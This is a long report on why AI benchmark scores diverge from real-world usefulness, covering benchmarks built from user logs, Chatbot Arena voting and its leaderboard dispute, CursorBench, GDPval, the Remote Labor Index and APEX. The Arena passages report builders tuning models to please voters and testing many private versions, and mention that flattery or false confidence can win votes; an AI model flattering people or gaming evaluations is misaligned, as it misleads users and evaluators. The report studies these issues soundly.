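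The previous versions of these models were also close on the index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record in mathematics, but trailed by three points in software engineering. Those two models then tied on Epoch AI's own tasks. Models that nearly tied on the index therefore received equal grades in October and very unequal ones in November, which is a good reason for a buyer not to treat close rivals as interchangeable.

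The result does not show that Fable 5.2 is the better model for everyone. Epoch AI mainly produces research, data and charts about AI, and its standards include its own house style. A law firm could reasonably care much more about other things. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, though they thought it was bad at software engineering.

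One organisation's tasks are also a small sample. Suppose the difference between two models varies across kinds of work with a standard deviation of 20 points. An average over five kinds would have a standard error of about 9 points, and a lead of 17 points would be only about twice that. Epoch AI can be fairly confident about which model did better on the tasks it graded, but much less confident that the same model would do better on five other kinds of office work.

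### Trials with better results

Hong and colleagues found that Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch AI now partly automates that step. This is the clearest example here of a model doing as well at real work as a high benchmark score would suggest.

Epoch AI also removed the chart task from its evaluation, which makes the average harder to interpret. If it keeps removing tasks that models can do, the average will cover only the ones they still fail. The average could then stay around 65% for years while models take over more of the work.

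A trial with medical students had a much more encouraging result than the Oxford one. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed cases of rheumatic disease, and half of the students used a language model. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. On one rare blood vessel disease, the figures were 85.3% and 0%.

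The students probably did better than the Oxford participants because their medical training helped them choose which findings to give the model and judge its suggestions. Training does not guarantee a benefit, though. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. The students' cases may also have suited the model, since many students had little chance of recognising the rare disease unaided.

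In the largest of these medical trials, 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients at 16 primary care facilities in Kenya in 2025. About half of the officers had a language model built into their record system. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

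The trial found no safety problem and no clear benefit. Treatment failure was rare in both groups, so even a useful model could have prevented only a few failures. If the adjusted estimate were exactly right, the model would prevent about five failures per 1,000 patients. This result is hard to compare with what benchmarks suggested, because nobody can convert a medical exam score into an expected number of treatment failures.

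### Which gaps better questions would close

The studies differ in how well they separate the four causes. The best evidence comes from the ones that changed one thing and kept the rest the same.

| Cause of the gap | Most relevant evidence | Would a new item source remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks | Hong and colleagues, though other things changed too | Yes |
| Stricter standards | METR's maintainer review | No, the scoring has to change |
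| A person asks and decides | Bean and colleagues' medical trial | No, people have to take part |
| Missing context | OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* | Only partly |

The maintainer review isolates the effect of grading standards because the maintainers and the tests judged the same patches for the same tasks. New bug reports would not close the gap between their scores if the program still checked only the tests. The benchmark's maker would have to add human reviewers or an automatic grader that reliably agrees with them. Repeating runs and recording how serious each error was would address the problems that Perrett and colleagues found.

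The medical trial isolates the effect of the person fairly well, since the scenarios and the lists of correct conditions stayed the same. METR's developer trial also involved people, but its main result was the total effect on working time. That result combines the effects of code quality and the time spent writing prompts and checking output, so it can't show which caused the change.

Epoch AI's grading changed the tasks, the standard and the available context at once. It helps in deciding whether to hand over a job, but it can't show how much each change lowered the scores. Epoch AI could measure this by also scoring the same outputs with a simple automatic rule, and by giving some models a full briefing and others only the usual instructions. The Remote Labor Index likewise combines real freelance projects with a demanding standard, with human judges comparing each result to a professional's,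 according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

Missing context is the most awkward of the four, because it can make a benchmark either too easy or too hard. Medical exams supply facts that a patient may forget to mention, so they make the job look easier than it is. Software benchmarks can be too hard. OpenAI points out that people wrote bug reports during long exchanges between contributors and maintainers, and a model that gets only the report can't ask what a maintainer meant.

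Taking items from real use will fix this only if the maker also supplies the rest of the exchange or lets the model ask questions. In medicine, a benchmark made from patients' own messages would at least show whether a model notices that a patient has left out a symptom, but it could not show whether the patient would take the model's advice.

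## Benchmarks built from user requests and live use

Benchmark makers can make their questions more realistic by drawing on requests that people have actually typed. They can filter a usage log down to a fixed set of items, select the public benchmark items closest to real questions, or let people send their own requests to two models and vote for the better answer. All three methods bring a test closer to deployed use, but each distorts the mix of requests in a different way.

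### Filtering a log into a fixed test

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) built *WildBench* by reducing the million ChatGPT conversations in WildChat to 1,024 tasks. They first dropped requests shorter than 10 tokens or longer than 3,000 (a token is a word or part of one), along with toxic or non-English text, near-duplicates and conversations of more than five turns. They also kept only the last conversation from each device, so that no heavy user could supply many tasks. Three language models then rated the difficulty of the remaining tasks, and the researchers excluded any that all three rated easy. They drew 1,500 tasks from those left, roughly matching WildChat's mix of task types, and human reviewers removed the nonsensical ones.

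*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes BenchBuilder, a program that automatically builds a benchmark from prompts submitted to the voting site Chatbot Arena. BenchBuilder groups the prompts by topic, and GPT-4-Turbo gives each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it has, such as asking for something specific, requiring specialist knowledge and having a real-world use. BenchBuilder discards prompts with fewer than six points and topics that average fewer than five, then samples evenly from the remaining topics to create the benchmark, called Arena-Hard. The filtering cost about $500, whereas about as many questions from specialists cost more than $120,000 for the benchmark GPQA.

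| Stage | WildBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Raw material | About 1,000,000 conversations | 200,000 prompts |
| Grouping by topic | Not used | 4,000 topics |
| After the difficulty or quality filter | No count given | Over 500 topics |
| Sample | 1,500 tasks | 500 prompts, two from each of 250 topics |
| After human review | 1,024 tasks | No review |

Li and colleagues also ran BenchBuilder on 150,000 WildChat requests. Just over 4,500 of them, or 3%, survived in the topics it kept.

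Filtering this heavily can stop a benchmark from reflecting real use, which is the reason for using a log. BenchBuilder scored topics such as game development and mathematical proofs highly and "Flirty Texting Strategies" poorly. Lin and colleagues found that coding and debugging made up more than 57% of Arena-Hard, a far larger share than in consumer ChatGPT use. WildBench's sampling preserves the mix of task types much better, but it leaves out the easy requests within each type.

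Filtering makes sense if the aim is to rank models, because requests that every model handles equally well add nothing to a comparison. Li and colleagues tested this with two sets of 250 WildChat prompts, one selected by BenchBuilder and the other at random. The model rankings from BenchBuilder's set had a rank correlation of 0.915 with those from Chatbot Arena's votes, compared with 0.455 for the random set.

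Chance does not fully explain the random set's poor result, because the set still separated 75.6% of model pairs with confidence but often ranked them in a different order from the voters. The LLM judge may be responsible, because when two answers to an easy question are both fine, it has to choose between them on something else, such as length. If the judge is responsible, realistic requests with weak grading can be a worse guide than a skewed selection of requests. The filtered set still can't show how often a model satisfies everyday requests, because it contains hardly any.

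### Grading answers that have no key

A request for a business plan has no single right answer, so both benchmarks use an LLM judge. WildBench gives its judge a checklist of five to ten questions for each task. One user wanted a "beautiful and poetic" essay on the G20 summit, and the checklist includes questions on whether the essay has more than 1,200 words and whether it includes ancient Indian history.

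In WildBench's main score, the judge compares a model's answer with a baseline model's. A much better answer earns 1 point, a slightly better one 0.5 and a tie 0, while a slightly worse answer loses 0.5 and a much worse one loses 1. If a model's answers to four tasks are much better, slightly better, equal and slightly worse, it averages (1 + 0.5 + 0 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.25.

LLM judges tend to prefer long answers, so WildBench turns a slight win into a tie if the winning answer is longer by more than a set number of characters. In the example, that would cut the score to 0.125 if the slightly better answer were too long. WildBench also averages scores against three baselines of different strength. Arena-Hard uses one baseline and runs the judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first.

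Even with these precautions, WildBench relies heavily on one model. GPT-4-Turbo helped to rate the tasks' difficulty and write the checklists, judged the answers, and served as one of the baselines. Human reviewers went over the checklists, which should catch odd criteria, but a bias toward a certain style of answer would be harder to spot.

The main evidence that the judging works is its agreement with Chatbot Arena. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 for the top-ranking models, compared with 0.91 for Arena-Hard. Li and colleagues advertise 98.6% for Arena-Hard, although their comparison of 20 models also gives a rank correlation of 93.2%. Any bias that the judge shares with Chatbot Arena's voters would raise all these figures.

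### Matching public questions to real ones

Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) built *MixEval* to cover the range of questions real users ask without relying on an LLM judge's preferences. They trained a language model to recognise users' questions in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used it to find about two million. They then matched each question to the most similar item in a pool of 18 public benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K.

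A program measures similarity by turning each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. If **q** is the list for a web question and **b** the list for a benchmark item, both scaled to length 1, their similarity is Σ *q*<sub>i</sub>*b*<sub>i</sub>. For each web question, the program picks the most similar benchmark item within a length limit. This produced a benchmark of 4,000 items with known answers and a harder set of 1,000.

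MixEval's mix of topics therefore largely reflects what people ask about on the web. Specialised sets such as GSM8K and GPQA make up a smaller share of it than of the original pool. MixEval's rankings had a correlation of 0.93 with Chatbot Arena's, and the rankings from its harder set had a correlation of 0.96. Ni and colleagues attribute these correlations mainly to the mix of questions and the impartial grading.

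The test can also be refreshed by matching a new batch of web questions. Doing so replaced about 85% of the test's questions and barely changed the scores. Refreshing makes it harder to tune a model to one version, but it is a weaker defence against contamination because every item still comes from a public benchmark. A model that has memorised all of MMLU can also answer any MMLU items in the next version.

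MixEval's bigger limitation is that it matches the subject of a user's request better than its purpose. A request to soften an angry letter to a landlord could at best match a multiple-choice question about tenancy. Users want a lot of editing and drafting, which questions with one correct answer don't capture well.

Ni and colleagues' comparison also gives some evidence against the usual complaint that exam benchmarks don't reflect real use. MMLU's topics were among the closest to those of web questions, probably because it covers 57 subjects. Prompts from Chatbot Arena were more technical than web questions, even though real people wrote them.

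### Reweighting existing scores

Anyone who has separate scores for different kinds of task can change the mix without choosing new items or running a model again. It only takes a new set of weights *w*<sub>k</sub> in the weighted average *S* = Σ *w*<sub>k</sub> *s*<sub>k</sub>, where *s*<sub>k</sub> is the model's score on tasks of kind *k*. Two invented models show how much this can matter:

| | Coding | Writing | Advice | Benchmark weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | User weights (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) |
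|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 50 | 83 | 59 |
| Model B | 75 | 75 | 70 | 74.5 | 73 |

With the benchmark's weights, A scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.1 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 83 and leads by 8.5 points. With the users' weights, it scores 0.1 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 + 0.4 × 50 = 59 and trails by 14 points. If the weights for writing and advice stay in a ratio of five to four, A leads only when coding has more than about 53% of the total weight.

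If model A scores at least as well as model B on every kind of task, no choice of weights can rank B above A, because the difference between their overall scores, Σ *w*<sub>k</sub>(*s*<sub>A,k</sub> − *s*<sub>B,k</sub>), can't be negative. This is common when one model is much stronger than the other. Weights matter most when two models are close overall but have different strengths.

Choosing weights takes some care. The usage shares from Miller and Tang overlap, for example, so scaling them down to total 100% would still give extra weight to tasks that appear under several capabilities.

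Reweighting also assumes that a benchmark's items of each kind resemble users' requests of that kind. If the writing items are all poems and users mostly want emails, the formula will give writing the right weight, but the writing score will still be based only on poems.

### Voting on live requests

Chatbot Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, tests models on whatever requests its visitors type, rather than on questions chosen by its makers. Each visitor sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. New requests arrive every day, so a model can't simply memorise the test.

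The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in competitive games. On its scale, the probability that voters prefer model A to model B is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>),

where *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub> are the ratings. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead only 51%. The method can compare two models that have never met, provided that a chain of other contests connects them.

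Many visitors are trying out models rather than doing a real task, so they may vote for an answer without ever using it. Copilot Arena, an add-on for a popular code editor, gets closer to real work. It offers programmers two suggestions for the code they are writing, and they use the one they pick. Its volunteers were a small group, with about 2,500 downloads and more than 10,000 of these comparisons by November 2024.

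### Votes and style

People also vote for answers that look good. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced "style control". It adds terms to the rating formula for differences in length and in the numbers of headings, bold passages and list items. The adjusted ratings estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

According to Arena, style control moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither ranking is simply correct. A longer answer may win because it contains a useful warning, and style control can remove some of the credit for that. It also adjusts only for features that a program can count, so flattery or false confidence can still win votes.

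In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on Arena that was "customized" to appeal to voters, and it had not made that clear, according to an Arena statement that Willison (2025) quotes. The site released more than 2,000 of the contests for inspection and added the version that the public could download. *Hello from LMArena*, published under the site's earlier name, defends tuning models to the preferences of millions of people. That is reasonable if those people can then use the tuned model, but the Llama 4 version that voters had judged was not the one the public could download.

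### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused the site of favouring a few large companies. They drew on data from two million contests and 243 models. They disclosed that several of them worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some developers tested many unnamed versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result. The paper counted 27 such versions from Meta and ten from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories.

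How much private testing helps is disputed. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another, about 50 points from testing 20. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that these estimates depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new votes arrive.

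The two sides partly measure different things. If all 50 versions are equally good, the one with the highest score leads only by luck. The standard error of a rating after *n* votes against equal opponents is roughly 347/√*n*, or about 6 points for 3,000 votes. The luckiest of 50 equal models would on average score about 2.25 standard errors too high, or 14 points, which is close to LMArena's figure. New votes would gradually remove this advantage.

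But if voters really like some versions more than others, new votes will confirm the winner's lead. LMArena considers this a service, since "a good benchmark should help people find the best model." Singh and colleagues worry that the winner may be best only at pleasing the site's voters. In both cases, a builder with many private entries has an advantage over a builder with one.

Singh and colleagues also ran a small test on the live site. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly points out that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But this also means that two models can be equally good even when four others rank between them. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" next to each rank, showing the best and worst positions consistent with the votes.

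Another complaint was that the site showed some models far more often than others, which let their builders collect more of the prompts that visitors send. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them. LMArena replied that the critics had undercounted open models, which officially made up 40.9%. That is close to the 38.6% left for all other models after Singh and colleagues attribute 61.4% of the data to proprietary ones.

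To test how much such data helps, the researchers trained a model on mixtures with different shares of it. As the share of Arena data rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge instead of human votes. The experiment therefore can't show how many rating points the data would add on the live site, but a large gain on one test and little elsewhere is what one would expect from training for that test.

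LMArena denied favouring any builder. It said that any builder could submit as many versions as the system could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. LMSYS (2024) had mentioned "preview testing" in its March 2024 policy, but the policy probably hadn't made clear that builders could test several versions, since LMArena promised to state this explicitly.

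### What the site changed

The site, now called Arena, has since rewritten its rules. The table compares the five recommendations from Singh and colleagues with Arena's later policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's later policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, with no withdrawals | Builders get results for unreleased models privately and can withdraw those models |
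| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Builders may test several, with no stated limit |
| Remove equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Show models with uncertain ratings more often | Public models usually have an equal chance, with adjustments |
| List every model removed | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena fully adopted only the last of these, but it made other changes. A model that builders tested privately now gets a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on the released version, which addresses scores that are high by luck. A builder that wants a score for a model before its release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, which addresses the Llama 4 problem. Neither rule stops a builder from trying many versions and releasing the one that voters like best.

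*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the site incorporated in April 2025 and had reached $100 million in annualised revenue from paid evaluations by June 2026. Its early investors included the University of California, according to *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* (Roof and Drew). Investors valued it at $3.1 billion by October 2026, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

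Arena may therefore earn money from companies that it also ranks. It has published its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check the calculation but not the private tests.

### Tests from a company's own product

Companies that sell AI products can build tests from their own logs. Cursor, which makes a programming tool and trains its own models, built CursorBench this way. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, explains that the tasks come from sessions in which the company's own engineers used the tool.

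The median solution to these tasks changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and a related multilingual benchmark. The median request is 390 characters long, compared with between 1,185 and 3,055 in public benchmarks. In one task, an engineer complains that a process reports failure even though its second and third attempts worked. The model has to search the code and the system's logs, which contain misleading warnings, and trace the fault to a bug in another tool.

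Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes an even shorter request, just an error report and the word "fix". Arena-Hard's filter marks down prompts this vague.

For CursorBench 4.1, Cursor publishes each model's score, cost per task, amount of text used and number of steps taken. Gemini 4 Neon leads with 65.4% at $10.67 per task, while Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting scores 61.3% at $48.11. In 2020, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky asked for leaderboards to show costs, as Cursor does here.

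CursorBench's tasks are private, apart from a few examples, and so is most of the code they depend on. Outsiders therefore can't audit the tasks as OpenAI audited SWE-bench. Epoch AI also lists CursorBench scores, but it copies them from Cursor's leaderboard, so they aren't an independent check. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of private evaluation, including that models may become too closely adapted to one test's format and subjects.

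Cursor's own models may have an advantage on CursorBench even if no task has leaked. Cursor trains them in a close copy of its product and on the kinds of work its users do most. This presumably benefits customers, but a rival model may score lower only because it has had less training with Cursor's tools.

Cursor's engineers are also unusual users, since they build AI tools for a living. The results are probably good evidence about similar programmers working in large codebases, but they are weaker evidence about a scientist who writes an occasional script.

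Cursor updates the tasks as people's habits change. Version 3.0 covered editing, reorganising and repairing code, and later versions added planning, code review and long-running jobs. This keeps the test current, but scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. Cursor's Composer 2 scored 61.3% in March 2026 and Fable 5.2 scored the same on version 4.1, but the two models did different tasks.

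A model builder can run a similar test on a much larger scale by replaying past requests to its chatbot through a new model. This works well for a user's first message but less well for later ones, which were reactions to the old model's answers. For example, if the new model asks a sensible question instead of guessing, the log contains no reply to it.

Outsiders can do little to check the result of a test built from user requests if the builder publishes only the final percentage. They would also need to know how the builder chose the requests, who graded the answers and which kinds of conversation it left out. An auditor could inspect a random sample under a confidentiality agreement, which would allow some scrutiny without making users' messages public.

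### Giving researchers access to usage data

Researchers can learn a lot from private logs without reading the messages, and different questions call for different amounts of access.

Counts of requests by category are enough for reweighting, and OpenAI and Anthropic already publish some. To make them comparable, the companies would have to agree on one list of categories and on whether to count messages or conversations. They would also need to include their business products, or at least report them separately.

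Researchers need a way to use the data to answer their own questions. In Anthropic's 2026 pilot, outside groups designed studies and the company returned the totals. A larger program of this kind would need staff time, a fair way to choose projects, and someone independent to confirm that the company ran each study as designed.

A company could also run MixEval's matching on its own logs. Researchers would send it a pool of public benchmark items, and the company would report how often each item was the closest match to a user's request. No messages would leave the company, but it would have to withhold very small counts because they might reveal something about one person. The results would show which public items deserve more weight and which requests have no good match.

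Researchers need users' actual requests to write new items. Donated conversations are the simplest source, as WildChat has shown. A good collection needs informed consent, careful removal of personal details and an effort to recruit people who wouldn't normally volunteer. Some of it should also stay unpublished so that model developers don't train on it. Lin and colleagues arranged for WildChat's team to keep WildBench's tasks out of the public dataset for this reason.

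Supervised access to full logs would avoid the bias towards volunteers. Approved researchers would work on the company's computers or in a secure facility, and someone would check whatever they took out. Such access would need a legal basis, money and rules about publication. Making a benchmark this way is also awkward because a test item taken from a log is private data. Researchers would have to rewrite it, and each rewrite could make the request less realistic by clarifying vague wording or adding missing context.

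The most informative test would have an independent organisation hold a random sample of real requests and run every company's models on them. The organisation would need to replace the sample regularly and have people with relevant knowledge grade at least some of the answers. Privacy is the main obstacle, because the test would send messages from one company's users to its competitors. The organisation could ask those users for permission first, or run the models on computers it controls, if the companies allowed it.

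## Benchmarks built from professional work

A benchmark maker can start from work that employers and clients pay for, rather than from usage logs, and test whether a model can do it. This section covers three benchmarks of this kind, GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX.

### How paid work becomes a test

The benchmark's maker chooses occupations, usually from wage statistics or the categories of a freelance site, and recruits people who work in them. Each recruit turns a piece of their past work into a task, with a written request, the necessary files and often the finished product. Reviewers then check that the task is realistic and that another professional in the field could do it with the files supplied.

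Graders can use a rubric, which is a list of criteria written by someone in the occupation. For a lawyer's memo on a lease, the criteria might include giving the correct notice period and spotting a missing insurance clause. The score is usually the share of criteria the memo meets. Graders can also compare the model's work with the professional's, ideally without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or declare a tie.

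Graders can apply a rubric quickly, but they can give credit only for what its writer thought to list. If they instead compare the model's work with a professional's, they can consider anything they notice, though the result also depends on how good the professional's work was. Experts often disagree with either method, so benchmark makers have several people grade the same work and report how often they agree.

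### GDPval

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues describe a benchmark that OpenAI made and funded. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and in each sector chose the five or so mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. They used GPT-4o to classify O*NET tasks as digital or non-digital, and counted an occupation as mainly digital if at least 60% of its work was digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

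OpenAI accepted fewer than a tenth of the people who applied to write tasks. Those it accepted had an average of 14 years' experience and earned at least $40 an hour for the work. They produced 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and every task went through at least three human reviews. OpenAI has published the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five for each occupation.

To grade the public tasks, OpenAI collected three attempts at each task from each model. Three experts from the occupation then compared each attempt with the human professional's work. Patwardhan and colleagues score a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and define the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. The experts' average agreement was 71%, while graders who picked winners by tossing a coin would reach 50%. The result on a single task is therefore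 unreliable, but much of the noise averages out over 1,980 comparisons per model.

The grading was not perfectly blind either. OpenAI removed model names from the files, but Grok's outputs occasionally included its name, and some graders may have recognised a model by its style, which OpenAI did not change.

Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, did best of the first seven models, matching or beating the human product in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5 was better at following instructions, while Claude produced better-looking documents and slides. Other experts reviewed the GPT-5 products that had lost and rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic (about 3% were catastrophic). In 23% of ratings, unlike the first grader, they preferred GPT-5's version. They considered most of the rest usable but weaker than the human's.

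Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time an expert would save by trying a model once and redoing its failures by hand, as in the earlier example of software repairs. If the model takes *M* minutes, checking takes *R*, the human takes *H* and the model wins with probability *w*, the expected time is

*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*.

An expert needed 404 minutes on average for a task and 109 minutes to check a model's attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39.0% of the time, so the expected time per task when the expert tries the model first is *T* = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it would make the expert only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the expert would have been slower than working alone. The estimate leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes and the checking that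 human work usually gets.

By November 2026 the leading models scored far higher on the public tasks, though under different rules. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 88.3%, with the next four models within two points. According to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, that figure is the average score from an LLM judge on 213 of the tasks, so it can't be compared with the 47.6% from human graders. OpenAI had chosen win rates partly to avoid a ceiling, since it could replace the human products with stronger ones. Mercor's average score does have a ceiling, and the best models are getting close to it.

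Mercor also had experts write 132 new tasks in the style of GDPval. On this extended version, Opus 5.5 drops to 75.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 drops from 86.6% to 68.7%, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores highest, at 76.4%. The scores may have dropped because model builders trained on the public tasks or similar ones, or because the new tasks are harder. Mercor's additions vary in difficulty; when it extended Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 44.9% to 70.7%.

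### The Remote Labor Index

GDPval's experts wrote tasks based on their work. For *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI mostly bought work that freelancers had already done. They recruited 358 freelancers on the website Upwork and paid an average of $41 for each past project, including the brief, the client's files and the finished work. They kept 240 of the 550 projects, and ten of those are public.

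The projects include work in architecture, video, product design, games and data analysis. They took the freelancers a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, and the median price was $200. In one project, described by the Center for AI Safety, a client wants an engagement ring redrawn with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one. The agent gets a photograph and a table of measurements, and has to deliver a 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in two colours of gold.

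Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. The evaluators know which product is the human's, so bias against AI work could lower the scores. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics but dropped them because a design could meet every rubric criterion and still look amateurish.

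Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of careful grading than it seems, because nearly all the early work failed. Two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. At a pass rate of 41%, random graders would agree only about 52% of the time, so a new measurement of agreement would be much more informative. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

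Manus, the best agent at the launch in October 2025, automated 2.5% of the projects. The projects it completed were cheaper than average, so it earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Common failures included corrupt files and incomplete work, such as missing parts or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

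Scores have risen quickly since then. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 of the 240 projects, and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% up to July came from better equipment rather than better models. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports a budget of $30 per project for the early agents. In July the budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and each agent had up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised the work until the second agent accepted it or the money ran out. The July setup is a fair way to find out what current systems can do.

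Mazeika and colleagues state that only the 230 private projects count toward the scores, but the rates published up to July match whole numbers of projects out of 240, not 230. The ten public projects therefore seem to be included. They could add at most about four percentage points, so this matters little for the overall trend.

### APEX

Mercor's APEX benchmarks are graded with rubrics. APEX-1 has 400 tasks from investment banking, management consulting, corporate law and primary care medicine, each of which the model answers in a single turn. APEX-Agents has 240 longer tasks in banking, law and consulting that require the model to work across several office programs. Mercor also made separate tests for accounting with the finance company Ramp and for software with Cognition, which makes a coding agent.

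Mercor's experts come from firms such as Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and Latham & Watkins. The experts write a rubric for each task, and an LLM judge grades each criterion separately. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led Mercor's APEX-1 benchmark with 81.1%, and another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, led its APEX-Agents benchmark with 84.2%. The margins of error on APEX-Agents are more than four points, so its top three models are hard to rank.

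| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maker** | OpenAI | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Mercor |
| **Tasks** | 1,320, based on experts' past work | 240, mostly finished freelance projects | 400, written by professionals |
| **Public tasks** | 220 | 10 | A sample |
| **Grading** | Experts compare blind with a human product | Evaluators compare openly with a human product | An LLM judge applies an expert's rubric |

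A rubric score also depends heavily on how the benchmark's maker combines the criteria into a result. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes a test of 50 professional tax assignments, and an attempt passes only if it earns at least 95% on the rubric. The best model passes 10.8% of the time. APEX-1 averages the rubric scores instead, so a model gets credit for work that is mostly right.

An invented example shows how far apart the two rules can be. Suppose each task has 20 equally weighted criteria, and a model has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its average score will be 90%. To pass at 95% it has to meet at least 19 criteria, and the probability of that is

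0.9<sup>20</sup> + 20 × 0.1 × 0.9<sup>19</sup> ≈ 0.39.

The same work could therefore score 90% on one leaderboard and 39% on another. The 39% is more relevant to a client if one wrong number makes a tax return useless, while the 90% is more relevant to someone who will correct the draft anyway. An APEX-1 score of 81.1% doesn't show how many of the documents a bank or law firm could have used without changes.

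### The strongest claim a GDPval score supports

Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, offer a method for deciding how much to conclude from such scores. The method is to identify the work activity a task represents, the setting in which the model does it, and the product the graders score. The researchers derived a list of 18 activities from O*NET, including analysis, inspection, advising and coordination. They consider an occupation too broad a unit, because it contains many activities, and a skill such as summarising too narrow.

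The setting includes the materials and tools the model gets, the role it plays, and where in the work it starts and stops. For instance, if the benchmark's maker has selected the relevant documents, the score is weak evidence of whether the model could have found them.

Hua and colleagues classify one of GDPval's public tasks as mainly inspection and design. The model plays a federal grants manager and has to create a tool for assessing how risky an applicant is. The request specifies the role, background, materials and form of the result, and the graders compare the finished tool with an expert's.

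A good result on this task is evidence that the model can produce a specified compliance document from a complete request, but not that it can administer grants. The task didn't include using the document to review an application, approving or filing anything, or revising the document after a complaint, all of which are a grants manager's responsibility.

A high score across all 220 tasks supports the same claim more broadly, for well-specified digital products in these occupations. It is much weaker evidence about any one occupation, because each has only five public tasks. If a model succeeds on three of five, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar tasks runs from about 23% to 88%. The public tasks also involve only 208 of the 1,470 tasks that O*NET lists for the 44 occupations. The first results therefore supported saying that Claude matches professionals on about half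 of these assignments, but not that it can do half of a professional's job.

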